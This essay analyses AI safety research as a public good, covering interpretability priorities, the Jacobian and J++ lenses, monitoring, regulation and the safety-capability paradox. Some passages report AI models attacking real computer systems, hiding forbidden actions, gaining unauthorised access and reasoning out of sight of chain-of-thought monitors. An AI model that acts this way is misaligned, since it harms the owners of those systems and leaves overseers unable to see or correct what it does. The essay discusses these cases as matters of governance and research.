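Researchers have begun to study what safety research is for. *Mapping public values in AI safety research*, a 2026 conference abstract by Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe, Liu Canhui and Noortje Marres, asks which public values safety researchers express and how they describe society's needs. O'Donovan and colleagues combine bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, with close qualitative analysis, and they want to compare the direction of research with what societies need.

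The project starts from a doubt about an assumption common in innovation policy, that more research is better wherever it leads. The direction of safety research matters because it can influence what kind of AI companies build. If researchers mostly make general-purpose agents easier to control, companies can deploy them in more places. Research on people's dependence on chatbots might instead lead companies to build less engaging products.

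O'Donovan and colleagues do not appear to have published any results yet. When they do, the comparison with society's needs will be more useful than a count of stated values, because almost every safety paper can claim to protect people. They will also have to decide whose account of society's needs to use. If they rely on government documents, for example, they may find that safety research matches those needs simply because safety researchers advised the government.

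### Information and the making of rules

Imperfect public information is also less of a problem in safety research than in capability research. Companies publish tests of dangerous abilities and give some outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, went further and gave a first snapshot of the share of the company's AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power.

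But one company chose these measurements, and its competitors have no duty to publish matching ones. A regular report from every leading laboratory, with safety research listed separately, would make it much easier to see whether safety was keeping up.

Safety expertise also gives companies influence over the law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. This isn't an imperfect monopoly, since companies often draft bills and elected legislators still decide whether to pass them. The risk is that legislators will have to rely on the companies' own experts to judge whether a bill would work.

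### Is eighteen months too short?

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, used to focus on a long-term project to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that over the past year the team had prioritized work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

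Lindsey gives several reasons. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. People have also relied on models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

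The shift could still be a case of Bozeman's short time horizon. Few companies can afford years of basic research on the inside of the most capable models, and academics usually can't study those models at all. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions researchers can test. Because two of the leading teams made the same choice within about a year, the long-term approach lost much of its support at once. The new priorities also suit the companies, which need to explain embarrassing incidents and get their next models ready for release.

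But a short project can serve a long-term value. A firefighter who thinks only minutes ahead may save a house that stands for another century. METR estimates that 18 months now brings roughly as much change at Anthropic as three years used to. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but a five-year plan to explain today's models could well finish after people had stopped using them.

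Lindsey also says that the complete explanation had proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text was going well. It isn't short-sighted to leave a method that isn't working for one that is, and the team is still doing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

The shift looks like a sensible response by one team to fast progress, though Anthropic is one of the companies driving that progress. Its researchers may be right to plan only 18 months ahead, but the competition that forces them to do so is still a public value failure. Governments could reduce the damage by paying universities to continue the slower work on open-weight models. This would cost much less than training new models.

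There is also some risk of a substitutability failure. Readable written reasoning is a valuable safeguard for everyone who relies on these models. If companies let it disappear because they expect internal monitoring to replace it, they will give up a tool that works, at least in part, for one that Lindsey says is not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The interpretability researchers are preparing for that loss, but whoever decided that companies could do without readable reasoning would be responsible for the failure.

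### Survival, dignity and opportunity

The criterion that safety research can best claim to pass is threat to subsistence, because many of its researchers are trying to prevent human extinction. Very little other AI research has that aim. But nobody can yet show how much safety research has reduced the danger.

The field has also harmed the dignity of people whose work it depends on. The workers in Nairobi who read descriptions of murder and child abuse for OpenAI were helping to build a safety filter to protect users. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued at the Stanford workshop that AI safety has to take account of cheap labour in poorer countries and give people there a part in decisions.

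The progressive opportunity criterion gives the least clear result. Defined broadly, AI safety includes research on models that treat job applicants unfairly, which directly concerns people's chance to use their talents. Safety researchers in the narrower sense mostly leave such work to ethics researchers. They try to recruit newcomers through prizes, career advice and fellowships, but there is little evidence about whether people from poorer backgrounds or countries can take these up.

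### From a published technique to fewer harms

A logic model helps show what would have to happen for a safety technique to protect anyone. The Jacobian lens, a method for reading an AI model's internal activity, is a useful example because Anthropic published it and researchers elsewhere have already improved it.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. A Jacobian is a grid that records how much each output number would change if an input number changed slightly. The Jacobian lens averages these grids over many positions in a text:

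*J* = (*J*₁ + *J*₂ + … + *J*ₙ) ÷ *n*

This gives one grid for each layer, which researchers use to translate the layer's activity into words. For example, if someone asks a model for the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens might show "France" in a middle layer before the model writes "Paris".

Some positions give very noisy results and spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, calculates a grid for each cluster and combines the grids using learned weights. In practice, the weighting mostly removes the bad clusters' influence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found in their tests that the new lens showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

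The table rates each link between this technique and fewer harms.

| Link | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The lens reveals hidden steps in a model's reasoning | Supported | Tests by its developers, with public code |
| A company uses such tools to investigate bad behaviour | Supported | Anthropic's team uses interpretability to study real incidents |
| Rivals adopt them | Weak | Ideas spread between companies, but no rival is known to rely on this lens |
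| They work after release | Weak | Anthropic runs related monitors on its products, but not as the main defence |
| Outsiders check them | Weak | Evaluators have access to some companies, within limits that the companies agreed to |
| Law requires them | Missing | No law appears to require companies to monitor a model's internal activity |
| Fewer people come to harm | Missing | Nobody appears to have measured the effect |

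The technique has spread well among researchers. The J++ lens includes an improvement from a separate project, and its developers released a demonstration on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Rival laboratories also appear to learn from one another. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda credits Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. But a laboratory can learn from a rival's paper without running the rival's monitor on every conversation.

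After release, a company can monitor only the models it runs itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a monitor, so publishing the lens doesn't stop a criminal from using Qwen. Monitoring could still protect most people who use AI through a large company's service.

In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had recently discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, one of its embedded assessors. An outside assessor that hopes to sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to soften its criticism. The talks also show that safety research can be commercially valuable, and a buyer could keep Goodfire's future methods private.

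California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the EU requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company could meet these general duties without examining its models' internal workings. Legislators could require companies to show that their monitoring catches a certain share of planted problems, whatever method they use. Requiring this particular lens by law would be a mistake, since a better one may appear within months.

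The link between safety research and fewer harms is the most important one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that even good tests of a model can't by themselves prevent harm when people use it, and that much of the necessary expertise lies outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's safety research therefore doesn't prevent every such incident, but these cases don't show how many others it has prevented.

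A company could measure this by introducing a monitor gradually. Suppose ten in every million agent sessions cause damage, and the monitor halves that rate. With a million sessions in each group, the company would expect ten harmful sessions without the monitor and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100 million in each group, it would expect 1,000 and 500, which would be clear evidence. Only companies with very many users can run such a study, so publishing the results would be especially useful.

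### Does safety research speed up AI?

Safety research can also make AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think some work is fairly easy to separate from capability, such as tools for detecting harmful content, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. Research on alignment, reliability and the supervision of very capable models is much harder to separate, because making a model more dependable usually makes it more useful.

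Training with human feedback is a well-known example. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its predictions to train the first. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make AI do what people want. It also made ChatGPT much easier to use, which brought customers and investment to the whole industry.

Interpretability could have a similar effect. Researchers who find out why a model makes a mistake can help correct it, whether the mistake is dangerous or only annoying. Knowing in detail how training changes a model might also help a company train the next one faster.

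The overlap makes it easy to exaggerate progress on safety. A 2024 study led by Richard Ren, which Blomquist and colleagues cite, found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety scores as a safety advance, a practice known as "safetywashing".

A technique that speeds up AI can still be worth having. Suppose it would reduce the risk from a given model by a share *s*, but the faster progress it causes would increase risk by a share *a*, because people have less time to prepare. Overall risk falls only if

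(1 − *s*)(1 + *a*) < 1

If the technique cuts risk by 20%, it does more good than harm as long as the extra speed raises the remaining risk by less than 25%. Nobody has good estimates of either number for a real technique. The extra speed may be small if companies would soon have discovered the technique while trying to improve their products.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that developers could share sensitive safety advances through trusted intermediaries, or publish the main principles without the details. This would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but also make the research harder to check and give developers an excuse to keep valuable methods to themselves. Developers should publish in full any safety work that is easy to separate from capabilities work, such as incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. For other safety work, they could record which projects their capability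 teams later used and let outside evaluators see the record.
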